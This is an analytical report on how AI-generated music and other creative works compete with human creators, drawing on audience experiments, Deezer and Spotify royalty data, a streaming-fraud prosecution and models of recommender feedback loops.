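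Neither comparison shows that AI songs are as good as the best human ones. Independent artists reasonably represent the musicians who compete with AI for playlist slots, but they don't represent stars.

### Does knowing change what people choose?

Researchers can isolate the effect of believing that AI made a work by giving everyone the same work and changing only what they say about its maker. Many such experiments have found that this belief lowers people's ratings. *Is This Book AI-Generated? (2026)* summarises several of them. In one, 565 people rated identical paintings lower for liking, beauty, novelty and meaning when they had an AI label.

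Readers give up nothing when they rate a story, however, so *AI Bias for Creative Writing* (Abel and Johnson, 2025) tested whether they would also spend less money and time on one they knew was written by AI. The researchers gave 654 Americans a short story by the AI model GPT-4, written in the style of the author Jason Brown. Half believed Brown had written it, and the other half knew it came from ChatGPT. Partway through, the researchers stopped the story and asked how much of a 50-cent bonus readers would give up to see the ending, and how many minutes of typing they would do for it. The price was set at random, so readers had nothing to gain by lying.

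Readers who knew the story came from AI rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower than the other group did, so their average rating fell at about the 39th percentile of the other group's ratings. But the two groups' offers of money differed by 0.2 cents, or 1.1%, and their offers of work by 1.7%. They also spent about the same time reading. Among the 36.6% who said they would pay more for human writing, the AI label lowered ratings by half a standard deviation but made no significant difference to offers of money or work.

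Abel and Johnson take this as a sign that people's professed bias against AI may not affect their spending. Their data are also consistent with a small effect. Across all readers, a rating one standard deviation higher went with an offer 4.8 cents higher, so a fall of 0.28 standard deviations should cut offers by only about 1.3 cents, a drop too small for the experiment to rule out. The experiment does rule out a large drop, at least for people already halfway through a story. Readers choosing a book from a shop page might still avoid AI, and so might people who buy human work partly to be seen supporting it.

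A smaller experiment found no reliable penalty for an AI label, even in ratings. Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, gave 254 people one of two AI stories of about 200 words. The average rating was 4.72 out of 7 with a human author's name and 4.52 with an AI label, a gap of about 0.14 standard deviations. With roughly 80 people in each group, chance could easily have produced that gap or hidden a real one as large as Abel and Johnson's.

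The label had a much bigger effect on how much work people thought had gone into the story. They typically estimated 148 minutes for the supposed human author and 6 minutes for the AI. People who imagined more effort also enjoyed the story more, though this does not prove that effort was the reason. Of the original 300 participants, 43 could not correctly recall the author line, although they had seen it just before reading the story. A small label on a crowded app would probably be even easier to miss.

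Conlon and Schwardmann ran a market for small computer games with real money and found no benefit from human origin. Players offered 6.8 cents more for an AI's game than for a human's when they did not know who had designed the games, and 6.0 cents more when they did. The difference between those two figures is well within the range of chance. Telling players that their money would go to the human designer did not help either. But the human designers had all used an AI coding agent, so the players were choosing between AI-assisted and fully AI-generated games. People who value craft may see little reason to pay extra for a game that a person made by sending three messages to a chatbot.

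The clearest sign that people will pay less for AI works comes from music, although the results vary by genre. Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement report two experiments in a working paper. In the main one, with 1,248 participants, telling listeners that a song came from AI reduced both their wish to hear it again and the amount they would pay. Most of the effect came from pop listeners. An earlier experiment with electronic dance music found no such effect, but it had only 425 participants and may have missed a modest one. Dance music listeners may also be more used to machine-made sound.

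Other music experiments have had mixed results on whether a label changes how people respond to a song. PsyPost's *An AI label fails to trigger negative bias* describes one in which researchers randomly attributed eight AI pop songs to a human or to AI, and the AI label did not put listeners off. But Wu and Holmes (2026) found that listeners engaged less deeply with music they believed to be by AI, even when a human had composed it, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI*.

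Studies by Andrew Edelblum and Joshua Poe may reconcile some of these findings. According to the University of Dayton's summary, *Listeners say they hate AI music* (2026), 88% of consumers said in the abstract that they preferred human music. But after listening for up to a minute, people rated the same AI song just as highly whether it was labelled as AI or human. Even those who enjoyed it, however, were 15–25% less willing to endorse it, for example by sharing it or exploring the artist. Edelblum and Poe argue in *Liking Without Endorsing* that music affects people's feelings so directly that its authorship matters less once they hear it.

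The reluctance to endorse AI music could matter more than the ratings. In Adler's theory, stardom depends on people talking about artists, so if listeners enjoy AI songs privately but don't mention them to friends, AI music can take up many hours of listening and still produce few stars.

### What people say and what is in their playlists

People state a much stronger preference for human-made work in surveys than they show in experiments. In *Struggle Premium (2026)*, 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work. About half that share said so in Abel and Johnson's study, after making an actual offer.

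Deezer (2026) repeated its 2025 survey and found that 80% of 9,000 people wanted labels on AI music. It also found that 41% of streaming users wanted to filter out fully AI-generated tracks, down from 45% in 2025, while 61% of users said they would listen to such music at least once out of curiosity. Deezer plans to introduce a filter before the end of 2026, and the share of users who switch it on will be better evidence of what listeners want than their survey answers.

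In the same survey, 74% of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. Deezer compared this with the libraries of more than 53,000 people who had joined it from other services in October 2026, and found at least one fully AI-generated track in nearly 57% of those libraries. The survey respondents were a different group, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many listeners have saved AI songs without knowing it.

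One track is a very low bar, though. If everyone's library had 500 tracks and AI songs were scattered among them at random, 57% of people would have at least one even if only one track in 600 came from AI. The figure also depends heavily on the accuracy of Deezer's detector. If the detector wrongly flagged one human track in 600, it would produce the same 57% in libraries with no AI music. Deezer also has a commercial interest in the result because it licenses the detector to other companies, as it says in *AI music toggle lets users filter content (2026)*. The 57% figure is good evidence that AI music has reached many libraries only if the detector makes very few mistakes. It is not evidence that people listen to much AI music, which draws only 1–3% of streams on Deezer.

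Attitudes have become more negative as AI music has become more common. In the United States, the share of people who consider AI a valuable tool for musicians fell by 17 points in a year, to 37%. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) reports that the entertainment data company Luminate also found that interest in AI music declined between May and November 2025, mainly because people who had felt positive about it changed their minds. About a third of respondents were indifferent.

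### AI acts in the charts

Friedrichsen and her co-authors report that an AI-generated song first entered the German charts in August 2024. The best-known American case followed in autumn 2025, when "Walk My Walk" reached number one on Billboard's Country Digital Song Sales chart. PYMNTS's *Who Made This Song?* reports that the song was credited to Breaking Rust, an artist who does not exist, and that few listeners knew AI had made it.

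The chart counts paid downloads in a single genre. Most people now stream their music, so a few thousand purchases in a week can be enough for first place, and a small group of enthusiastic buyers could account for them. "Walk My Walk" is therefore a much smaller hit than a number one on a main singles chart. Still, some people paid for the song rather than just hearing it on a playlist.

The Velvet Sundown, an AI band, attracted about a million monthly listeners on Spotify in 2025 before people discovered its origin, according to *Are you listening to bots?* by the Reuters journalist Jaspreet Singh (2025). Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026) reports that the band gained millions of streams within weeks, but that its songs also appeared in users' Discover Weekly recommendations and on other people's playlists with hundreds of thousands of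 followers. Anyone who heard one song in the background would count as a monthly listener, so the figure does not show how many fans the band had.

These successes show that AI songs can do well with audiences who mostly do not know the songs are AI-made. They are much weaker evidence that people will knowingly follow an AI act, or follow one for long. A week at the top of a sales chart and a monthly listener count measure only short-term popularity, whereas a human star's income depends on people coming back for years.

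### Where human origin matters most

Human origin probably matters least when nobody pays close attention to the work. *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications (2025)* compared AI and human music meant to make people feel calm or upbeat. About 60% of participants preferred the AI piece for calm and 42% preferred it for upbeat, but the study was too small to establish a real difference. Of the 34 people who preferred the calm AI piece, 32 thought a human had composed it, so the results do not show that people would be equally happy with music they knew to be artificial.

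The audience often has no say in whether AI or human work is used. Businesses choose background music and stock photographs, and they mainly want something suitable and cheap. Even customers who care about human art will rarely ask who made the music or photographs. Human creators in these markets could therefore lose their income even if most of the public want them to keep it.

Fans have more reason to care, because they follow a person as well as the work. In Deezer's 2026 survey, 54% of respondents considered it unacceptable for their favourite artist to use AI to make a whole track with little human involvement, while 45% found it acceptable for the artist to use AI for producing, mixing or mastering. Conlon and Schwardmann allow that a buyer's relationship with a particular maker might create a preference for human work that a label cannot. The players in their study knew only that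 the designers were human.

Much of what people pay for in a concert or a memoir is the human being. An audience goes to see someone sing, and a reader of a prison memoir wants an account by someone who was there. A model could write a more elegant prison memoir, but it would be fiction, and readers who found out would feel cheated however much they had enjoyed it. No comparable blind test exists for live performance, because the audience can see who is on stage. Both markets still depend to some extent on recorded music and published writing, since few people buy a ticket to hear a singer whose songs they have never heard.

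## How streaming royalties are shared and how much AI music takes

A song on a streaming service earns money each time it is played, even if the listener doesn't know who made it or isn't paying attention. AI music can therefore take income from human musicians without attracting fans. How much it takes depends on how the service divides its money, how many plays AI songs get, and how many of those plays are fake.

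### Dividing the pool

Streaming services don't pay a fixed price per play. As Cooke (2026) explains in *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*, each service shares its revenue every month with artists, labels, songwriters and music publishers. The money it sets aside for them is the royalty pool. Most services divide the pool pro rata, so that each work earns in proportion to its share of all streams:

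payment = pool × own streams ÷ all streams.

Suppose a small service has a royalty pool of $10,000 and a million streams in a month. A singer whose songs get 20,000 of those streams earns $200. Someone then uploads AI tracks that draw 50,000 additional streams. The singer still has her 20,000, but the total is now 1,050,000, so her payment falls to $190.48. The other artists also lose 4.8%, and the uploader collects $476. The singer would earn $200 only if the extra plays brought $500 of new money into the pool, such as from new subscribers. Most extra plays bring no new money, because people who pay a flat monthly fee don't pay more when they leave a playlist on overnight.

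AI music therefore costs human musicians money even when people would otherwise have played nothing. If the 50,000 AI plays had replaced human ones, human musicians as a group would have lost 5%, almost the same as before. But the loss would have fallen only on the musicians whose songs people stopped playing, instead of being spread across all of them.

Streaming services don't follow this formula exactly. *Louder & Clearer 2026* (2026), an analysis by Infinite Catalog, which sells royalty accounting software, describes two of Spotify's exceptions: tracks with fewer than 1,000 streams earn nothing, and artists can accept a lower rate in exchange for a better chance of being recommended. Deezer has its own payout model, so the formula only approximates what it pays.

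### Half of new tracks, a few per cent of plays

Deezer has the longest public record of AI uploads because it launched a detector in January 2025 and has published figures since. The first two figures come from Music Business Worldwide's *10,000 AI tracks uploaded daily to Deezer* and *AI music invasion doubles on Deezer*. The next two come from Deezer's *28% of all music delivered to streaming is now fully AI-generated* (2025) and its November 2025 release. Later figures come from Music Business Worldwide's *60,000 AI tracks hit Deezer daily* (2026), MusicRadar's *Daily deliveries keep increasing* (2026) and Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). The last column of the table is an estimate based on the other figures.

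| Month | Fully AI-generated tracks a day | Share of uploads | All other tracks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | 10% | 90,000 |
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | 91,000 |
| September 2025 | 30,000 | 28% | 77,000 |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | 97,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 94,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | about 90,000 |

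AI uploads grew ninefold in 17 months, while all other uploads stayed at roughly 90,000 a day. So far, there is no sign that people are uploading less. In October 2026 Deezer again reported nearly 90,000 AI uploads a day, so growth may have slowed, or Deezer may have reused its June figure.

Deezer's totals don't quite match its published daily figures. It reported 13.4 million AI tracks for 2025 and more than 42 million between January 2025 and August 2026. That leaves 28.6 million for eight months, or about 118,000 a day, well above any of the daily figures. The larger total may include older tracks that Deezer identified later.

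Fully AI-generated music accounts for only 1–3% of streams on Deezer. Deezer attributes this low share to its policy of keeping AI tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, so the figure is a poor guide to services without such a policy. AppleInsider's *AI songs are flooding Apple Music* reports an April 2026 interview in which Apple Music executive Oliver Schusser said that more than a third of the tracks the service receives are entirely AI-made but that they account for less than 0.5% of listening.

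Comparing AI's share of uploads (a third or a half) with its share of streams (a few per cent) exaggerates how badly AI songs do. The upload share is measured against new tracks only, while the stream share is measured against everything on the service, including decades of famous records. If a fifth of all listening went to music uploaded since January 2025, and nearly all AI plays were in that fifth, AI's share of listening to recent music would be 5–15%. A songwriter with a first single competes mostly for that part of the audience, so the overall figure understates the competition newcomers face from AI.

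Both of Deezer's figures also depend on its detector. Deezer says the detector misses about two in every 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than one in every 10,000 human ones. At those rates, only about 5% of libraries of 500 songs would contain a human track wrongly flagged as AI, so false alarms can't explain why Deezer found AI music in nearly 57% of its new users' libraries. But Deezer sells the detector and reported these error rates itself, and the detector works best on music from AI models it already covers. It is also meant to detect only fully AI-generated tracks, so the figures don't measure how much AI-assisted songs earn.

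### How much of the pool AI takes

Most of the AI plays on Deezer earn nothing. The company found that up to 85% of streams of fully AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, meaning that bots or paid accounts had played them to collect royalties, and it excluded those streams from payment. If AI tracks draw a share s of all streams and the service removes a fraction f of them as fraud, their share of a pro-rata pool is

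s(1 − f) / (1 − sf).

The denominator is less than 1 because the removed streams no longer count towards the total. With s = 3% and f = 85%, 97.45 of every 100 streams remain, and 0.45 of those are AI music, which therefore takes about 0.46% of the pool. With s = 1% and the same f, it takes about 0.15%. The table shows how much AI music's share of the pool depends on catching the fraud.

| AI share of streams | AI share of pool if 85% removed | If 50% removed | If none removed |
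|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.15% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 3% | 0.46% | 1.5% | 3% |
| 10% | 1.6% | 5.3% | 10% |

For a musician who would otherwise earn $7,300 a year from streaming, a loss of 0.46% comes to about $34, and a loss of 0.15% to about $11. Few people would notice either amount, let alone give up music because of it.

The two lower percentages are probably underestimates. "Up to 85%" is a maximum, so Deezer may have removed a smaller share of AI plays for much of the year. The fraud rate is also from 2025, while the stream share is from 2026. If uploaders have since become better at disguising bots, or if more listeners now choose to play AI music, AI takes more than 0.46%. The calculation also leaves out AI tracks that the detector misses.

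Deezer concludes that AI has a minimal effect on artists' royalties. That is probably right for its own service, but it depends on continual policing of fraud. A service with the same listening and no fraud controls would pay AI tracks 3% of its royalty pool, more than six times the share Deezer pays them.

If 85% of AI plays are fake, real plays of AI music make up 0.15–0.45% of all listening on Deezer. That is close to Schusser's figure for Apple Music, although his may include some fake plays. People on both services seem to spend very little time listening to fully AI-generated music, even though blind tests suggest that many of them would enjoy it.

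### Songs that only bots needed to hear

The best-documented case of AI streaming fraud is that of Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina. Smith used AI to generate hundreds of thousands of songs and ran programs that played them billions of times, according to Help Net Security's *Fake AI songs streamed billions of times, netting fraudster $10 million*. *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M* (Compton, 2026) reports that he used up to 10,000 bot accounts at a time. The scheme ran from 2017 to 2024. Smith pleaded guilty in March 2026, agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64, and was sentenced in October to 18 months in prison. The US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026) describes the case as the department's first criminal case of this kind, though Danish authorities had prosecuted a streaming fraudster earlier.

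A million plays of one unknown song would look suspicious, but billions of plays spread over hundreds of thousands of songs come to perhaps ten thousand each, which is much harder to spot. Smith therefore needed a huge number of songs, but they didn't have to be any good, because the listeners were bots. The scheme began years before AI could produce convincing pop music. It shows that if nobody checks who is listening, a cheap supply of songs can take money from musicians even when no one wants to hear those songs.

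Smith's lawyers argued that the fraud had no real effect on artists or songwriters. Prosecutors and music industry groups disagreed, and Cooke points out that money paid to scammers leaves less for everyone else. The pro-rata formula helps explain why both sides could find support for their view. Spotify's *Fighting Impersonation, Spam, and Deception* puts the company's 2024 payouts at $10 billion. If the whole $8.1 million had come out of that sum, a musician with $7,300 in royalties would have lost about $6. A loss that small is still theft, but it would have given no individual victim reason to complain, which may be one reason the scheme lasted seven years.

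Nobody knows how common such fraud is. According to 9to5Mac, Apple says manipulated plays make up less than 0.5% of streams on Apple Music, and that in 2025 it excluded about 2 billion of them and returned the royalties to the pool. Deezer's figure for its whole catalogue is 8%. Infinite Catalog cites an estimate of around 10% from Beatdapp, which sells fraud detection. At that rate, fraud would have amounted to $1.1 billion on Spotify in 2025. Some of the gap between these figures may reflect real differences between services, but a low figure can also mean that a service detects very little of the fraud on it.

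AI tracks probably account for only a minority of streaming fraud. If they drew at most 3% of Deezer's streams in 2025 and 85% of those were fake, then fake plays of AI tracks made up at most about 2.6% of all streams. Since 8% of all streams were fraudulent, at least two thirds of the fake plays would have gone to tracks that Deezer did not classify as AI. Generated songs make fraud easier to hide, but bots can play recordings by people just as well.

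### Who earns what on Spotify

Spotify's annual report (2026) has the most detailed public data on how musicians are faring overall, which Deezer's dilution figures do not show. Spotify paid out more than $11 billion in 2025. Eighty artists each generated more than $10 million, more than 1,500 generated over $1 million, and more than 13,800 generated at least $100,000. The artist ranked 100,000th generated about $7,300, compared with $350 for the artist at that rank in 2015.

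Spotify pays the royalties an artist's music generates to labels, distributors and publishers, who then pay the artist whatever their contracts require. A singer whose recordings generate $100,000 might receive most of it if she releases her own music, or a small fraction if she has a traditional record deal. She may also have to split the money with a band.

The counts set a minimum for how much goes to the top. Eighty artists with at least $10 million each account for $800 million. Another 1,420 with at least $1 million each account for $1.42 billion. Together that is $2.22 billion, or about 20% of the pool. The true share must be higher, since most of these artists earn more than the threshold they have passed. Infinite Catalog gives a finer breakdown of the top tier:

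| Royalties generated in 2025 | Artists | Minimum total |
|---|---|---|
| Over $10 million | 80 | $800 million |
| $5–10 million | 150 | $750 million |
| $2–5 million | 510 | $1,020 million |
| $1–2 million | 800 | $800 million |

These minimums add up to $3.37 billion, or about 31% of the pool. Infinite Catalog estimates the actual share at 49.6%. That is plausible, because the share would be about that size if artists in the three lower bands earned the midpoint of their band on average and the top 80 averaged $17 million each. Around 1,500 artists, 0.5% of those who generate at least $1,000, therefore probably receive between a third and a half of the money.

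At the other end, about 203,000 artists generate between $1,000 and $7,300 each, and together they account for at most 13% of the pool. These artists are the most exposed to competition from cheap background tracks. For most of them, Spotify is a small side income, which could disappear without much effect on the totals.

Spotify publishes these figures partly to defend itself. MusicRadar's *Spotify is the highest-paying retailer globally* notes that some critics see the annual report as public relations, and that the 2026 highlights don't mention AI music.

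### Has money moved to the top?

Infinite Catalog draws a much gloomier conclusion from the same counts. It estimates how much money each income tier receives in a year, divides this by the total pool, and compares the result with earlier years. It finds that artists earning above $1 million gained 3.52 percentage points of the pool between 2022 and 2025, at the expense of those below, and that the average payout per artist fell by 3.7%, to $36,280, or by about 12% after inflation. Infinite Catalog's customers include hundreds of independent labels and publishers, who would benefit from different payout rules. It campaigns for user-centric payout, in which each subscriber's fee goes only to the works that subscriber played.

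The fall in the average is weak evidence that musicians are worse off. Infinite Catalog counts only artists above $1,000, because Spotify doesn't report how many are below that. An artist whose royalties rise from $900 to $1,100 therefore enters the count and pulls the average down, even if nobody earns less. Most of the counted artists also generate far less than the average. The artist in 100,000th place is in the top third of the 303,000 counted, but generates only a fifth of the average.

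Fixed thresholds also affect the apparent shift to the top. The pool grew by about $2 billion, or roughly 22%, between 2022 and 2025. If every artist's royalties had grown by 22%, nobody's share would have changed, but everyone who had generated between about $820,000 and $1 million would have moved into the top tier. About 1,540 artists are now above $1 million and 740 are above $2 million, so the number roughly halves when the amount doubles. If that pattern holds within this range, about 300 artists are between $1 million and $1.22 million, and they account for about 3% of the pool. Their move into the top tier would explain most of the 3.52-point shift.

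Infinite Catalog says that more than $1 billion has shifted to the top tier, and attributes 81% of the shift to the 80 artists above $10 million. But 3.52% of an $11 billion pool is about $390 million, so the larger figure probably covers several years. Some of the gain at the very top may well be real, because the $1–2 million band's share fell while the shares of the bands above it rose, and rising thresholds wouldn't obviously produce that pattern. Still, the data don't support the claim that everyone below the superstars is losing income.

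In 2025 the trend partly reversed, and most lower and middle tiers increased their share. This is more surprising than Infinite Catalog suggests, because the pool grew another 10% that year, which, with fixed thresholds, should have raised the top tier's share again. Infinite Catalog's preferred explanation is that Spotify removed 75 million spam tracks. It argues that fake artists had mostly been in the lower tiers, so removing them raised those tiers' average earnings and therefore their share of the pool.

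The first half of that argument is reasonable, but the second does not follow. Suppose stars receive $50 of a $100 pool, genuine lesser-known artists $40, and spam accounts in the same tiers as those artists $10, so the lower tiers have 50%. If Spotify removes the spam and divides its $10 among the others in proportion to their earnings, the stars get $55.56 and the lesser-known artists $44.44. The genuine musicians all earn more, but the lower tiers' share has fallen to 44%. The purge could have raised that share only if people who had been hearing spam switched mainly to lesser-known artists. Infinite Catalog also considers this possible, on the grounds that people who don't notice spam are probably letting unfamiliar music play in the background.

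### How much of this is AI?

AI seems to have caused very little of the shift towards the top, since the timing is the opposite of what one would expect if AI were driving money away from ordinary musicians. Most of the shift happened between 2022 and 2024, and AI tracks still made up only about 10% of Deezer's uploads in January 2025. During 2025 their number rose fivefold, and the shift partly reversed.

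AI's share is also too small to explain the 3.52-point change, even if it took 0.46% of Spotify's pool. Dilution can't move money from the middle to the top either, because the pro-rata formula reduces every artist's payment by the same percentage. AI would have that effect only if people stopped playing lesser-known musicians and kept playing the stars. This could be happening with background music, but the tiers can't show whether it is.

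Spotify's tiers could hide a good deal of displacement because they count human artists and AI acts together. An AI persona that generates $50,000 is counted the same way as a musician who does. If AI acts replaced a thousand people in the middle tiers, the number of artists at each level could stay the same, and the change would not appear in the annual report. Only a service that combined its royalty accounts with an AI detector could measure this, and Spotify has published no such analysis in its tier data.

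### A forecast of a quarter

The most widely quoted prediction is far more alarming than these measurements. CISAC, the international confederation of societies that collect royalties for songwriters and other creators, commissioned a study with the consultancy PMP Strategy. According to Deezer, which took part, the study found nearly 25% of creators' revenues, or as much as €4 billion, would be at risk by 2028. *The Canary in the Coal Mine* (2025), a policy brief on Spotify and AI, puts the share at 24% and describes the €4 billion as an annual loss. It also cites a projection that AI-generated music will reach €16 billion a year by 2028.

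These numbers show some of the forecast's assumptions. If €4 billion is 24% of music creators' revenue, their total revenue is about €17 billion. If AI music brings in €16 billion while creators lose €4 billion, creators lose about €1 for every €4 spent on AI music, and the rest comes from new spending or from other parts of the industry. The assumption about how much the AI music market will grow matters most. A market of €16 billion would be larger than everything Spotify paid to the music industry in 2025.

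Under a pro-rata system, human creators would lose the forecast 24% of their streaming income only if AI tracks received 24% of paid streams or caused a similar loss in some other way. On Deezer's figures, AI tracks now receive between 0.15% and 0.46%, so their share would have to grow by a factor of about 50 to 160 in roughly two years. Even with fraudulent streams included, their share is 3%, an eighth of the 24% required.

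CISAC's member societies benefit from a large figure because it strengthens their case for making AI companies pay for music, and Deezer's detector business benefits from alarm. The projection could still be right, and "at risk" is a weaker claim than "lost", although people who repeat the figure often drop the distinction. AI songs' share of plays is low today, but it could rise much faster than it has so far if the songs improve until listeners choose them freely. Fraud controls would not prevent that.

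Creators' revenue also includes much more than streaming. Composers earn money when films, advertisements, television programmes and shops use their music, and if one of these buyers switches to AI, a composer can lose the entire fee. Such losses could be large well before AI music took 5% of streams, and they would not appear in Deezer's or Spotify's figures.

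## How recommendation systems raise or lower the reach of AI works

Recommendation systems pick much of what people play on streaming services. They predict which items each user is likely to play, watch or buy, and put those first. They could give AI works a much larger audience than they would otherwise have, or hide them from nearly all listeners. The outcome depends on the data the system learns from and the goal the service sets for it.

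### How the loop works

Suppose a service shows a listener twenty songs, and she plays five and skips the rest. The service retrains its recommender on her choices, so her next list depends partly on how she responded to this one. Musicians also notice which songs do well and make more like them. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes how creators shift towards formats and topics that attract strong engagement. The service then retrains the recommender on songs that its earlier recommendations helped to bring about, which creates a feedback loop.

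AI greatly shortens the last step, which is making new work that matches what is doing well. A songwriter who learns that quiet piano music is doing well might have a new piece ready in a month, while someone with a music generator can upload 500 variations by the next morning.

The service's records are a poor guide to people's tastes because the listener could choose only from the songs on her list. *Unbiased Recommender Systems with Implicit Feedback* (Islam, 2026) describes two common distortions. Position bias arises because people click on items near the top of a list regardless of how relevant they are, so software that learns from clicks overrates those items. Popularity bias is the tendency to show already popular items more than users' tastes warrant. Popular songs produce most of the data, the software treats their popularity as a sign that people will like them, and the extra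 showings make them more popular still.

Researchers use "popularity bias" to mean different things. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues, 2026), a study mostly by Amazon Music staff, distinguishes three meanings: the recommended songs may be very popular on average, the recommendations may concentrate on a few songs, or the recommended songs may be more popular than those a particular user normally plays. Popularity lift is one measure of the third. If a listener's usual songs have 10,000 plays on average and the songs recommended to her have 15,000, the lift is 50%.

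Schirmer and colleagues concentrate on this last meaning because the companies that run these services want satisfied users, whereas small artists have little leverage. Their method adjusts recommendations to each user's taste for popular or obscure items, and it worked well on several datasets of past behaviour. But this kind of correction does not distinguish obscure human songs from obscure AI ones. On a service where about half of new tracks are AI-generated, a listener who likes unknown artists might be recommended a lot of AI music.

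### Why early luck can last

A simple model shows how past popularity can shape future popularity. Suppose the chance that the next play goes to song i is

n_i^γ / Σ n_j^γ,

where n_i is the number of plays song i already has, the sum covers all the songs, and γ (gamma) sets how strongly the system favours popular songs. All the songs are equally good. If γ is 0, they all have the same chance, whatever their past plays.

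| γ | Chance of the next play for a song with 60 plays against one with 40 | For a newcomer with 1 play against a song with 1,000 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | 3% | Shares even out |
| 1 | 60% | 0.1% | Shares settle at levels that depend on early luck |
| 2 | 69% | 0.0001% | One song gets nearly everything |

Mathematicians call this a balls-in-bins process, with plays as balls and songs as bins. Oliveira and Spencer, in *Avoiding defeat in a balls-in-bins process with feedback*, describe the case of two bins. When γ is above 1, one song eventually gets every further play. When γ is exactly 1, both songs keep getting plays, but their shares settle at random levels. If each starts with a single play, every final split is equally likely, so there is a one in five chance that one song ends up with more than 90%. When γ is below 1, each song's share approaches 50%. If γ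 is between one half and 1, one song still eventually takes a permanent lead, but that lead shrinks as a share of total plays.

Early plays matter most because each one is a large share of the total. At γ = 1, a song with 4 of the first 10 plays has about a 25% chance of finishing ahead. With 40 of the first 100, its chance is about 2%, and with 400 of the first 1,000, it is less than one in a billion. Oliveira and Spencer prove that when γ is above 1/2, a trailing song's chance of taking the lead for good falls exponentially with the number of plays so far.

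The model can also account for differences in quality by multiplying each song's weight by a factor for its appeal. At γ = 0.5, a song with 20% more appeal ends up with 44% more plays. At γ = 0.9, it ends up with about six times as many, so small differences in talent produce stars, as Rosen argued. When γ is above 1, either song can come to dominate, and the early leader usually does, which is closer to Adler's account of stars who owe their position to luck.

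In the model, popularity bias can also protect famous human musicians from competition by large numbers of AI songs. Suppose a service has 1,000 established human songs with 10,000 plays each, and people add a million AI songs with one play each. At γ = 1, the AI songs together get 9% of the next plays. At γ = 1.5 they get 0.1%, and at γ = 0.5 they get 91%. A service that reduces popularity bias to help new human artists could therefore also give AI songs a large audience, unless it can tell AI songs from human ones. Real recommenders use much more than play counts, so no single value of γ describes them, but the conflict between helping new human artists and limiting the reach of AI songs does not depend on the exact formula.

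### Simulated users and creators

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulates a recommender that learns from choices its own recommendations have influenced. In each round, each of 100 simulated users picked one item, influenced by their own tastes and the order of the recommendations, and ten new items arrived. The study compared four kinds of recommender with random recommendations and with an ideal system that knew every user's true tastes. The results are averages over ten runs.

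The study measured how alike users had become by matching each user with the most similar other user and dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number either had chosen. When the recommenders trained only once, users' choices became slightly more alike and then returned to the level under the ideal system. When the recommenders retrained every round, the choices stayed more alike than under the ideal system and kept converging, without a corresponding gain in users' enjoyment of the items. Researchers call this homogenisation, and the users it affected most generally benefited least from the system.

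Recommenders that matched items to users by the items' content spread attention over more items than those that inferred tastes from patterns in everyone's choices, though both made users about equally similar to one another. Content-based recommenders might therefore give new songs more exposure, whether by humans or AI.

In this simulation, tastes never changed and creators never left. De Pasquale and colleagues let creators leave in a small example with 210 users. The first creator appeals strongly to two groups of 100 users. The second is the favourite of the remaining ten and has some appeal for one of the large groups. Almost nobody likes the third creator's work. If the recommender shows each user only their favourite item, the first creator gets 200 of the 210 showings, the second gets ten and the third gets none.

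Creators with much less than 10% of the showings nearly always leave. The second creator has less than 5%, so the ten users soon lose the work they like best, and their expected enjoyment falls from 0.9 to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. A recommender that gives everyone exactly what they want today can therefore make some of them worse off later.

One remedy is to guarantee every creator a minimum share of showings. With a minimum of 10%, a share at which a creator is as likely to stay as to leave, users' immediate enjoyment falls by about 13%, mostly because the service has to show the third creator's work to people who don't want it. Guaranteeing 10% to the second creator alone would reduce enjoyment by only about 3%. De Pasquale and colleagues therefore also consider a minimum that depends on how many users would like each creator's work, which protects the second creator without promoting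 the third.

If every creator were entitled to a fixed minimum of exposure, someone could open a thousand accounts, fill them with AI-generated songs and receive the minimum for each. A minimum based on appeal would exclude songs nobody likes, but it would protect popular AI songs as much as popular human ones. De Pasquale and colleagues also point out that some creators produce better work if they get support early on. This is a reason to show a beginner's songs more than their present appeal justifies, but it applies much less to someone uploading a model's output.

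### Evidence from live platforms

These results come from simulated people, and researchers rarely get to test such ideas on a working service. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025) screened 347 papers for *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* and found 24 that tested a remedy for bias over repeated rounds of learning. Fourteen used only simulation, seven used only live experiments that gave different groups of users different versions of a system, and three used both. Only two of the 24 dealt with music, and both relied on simulation.

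Only three of the ten studies with live experiments measured fairness. The others measured performance, such as how often people clicked. Because the review covers remedies, it doesn't estimate how strong popularity bias is on any service. Stoecker and colleagues also note that a feedback loop can help by bringing an excellent item to more people. It is hard to tell whether an item is popular because of its quality or because of the system.

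In *"Rich-Get-Richer"?*, Strauss, Yang and Mazzucato (2025) looked for the effects of recommendation in creators' incomes. They bought data from Patreon, where fans pay creators a monthly subscription, covering 104,719 creators in March of 2018, 2021 and 2024. Patreon does little to help fans discover new creators, so most fans find creators elsewhere. They selected creators who used one social media platform or none, and treated Patreon earnings as a measure of the attention creators received on their platform.

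Creators' earnings followed a power law above a fairly low level, often less than $70 a month. The share of creators who earn at least x is proportional to x^−(α−1), so a lower α (alpha) means more inequality. In 2024, α was 1.8 on YouTube, 1.84 on Instagram and 2.35 on Twitter, now called X. About one in six YouTube creators who earn at least a given amount earn at least ten times that amount, compared with about one in 22 on Twitter. Instagram's α fell from about 2.1 in an earlier year as the platform relied more on recommendations and less on the accounts people follow.

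Platforms with more unequal earnings also tended to have lower median earnings. The median was $47 a month on YouTube and $72 on Twitter. Strauss and colleagues conclude that when algorithms direct more attention to top creators, those in the middle lose the most.

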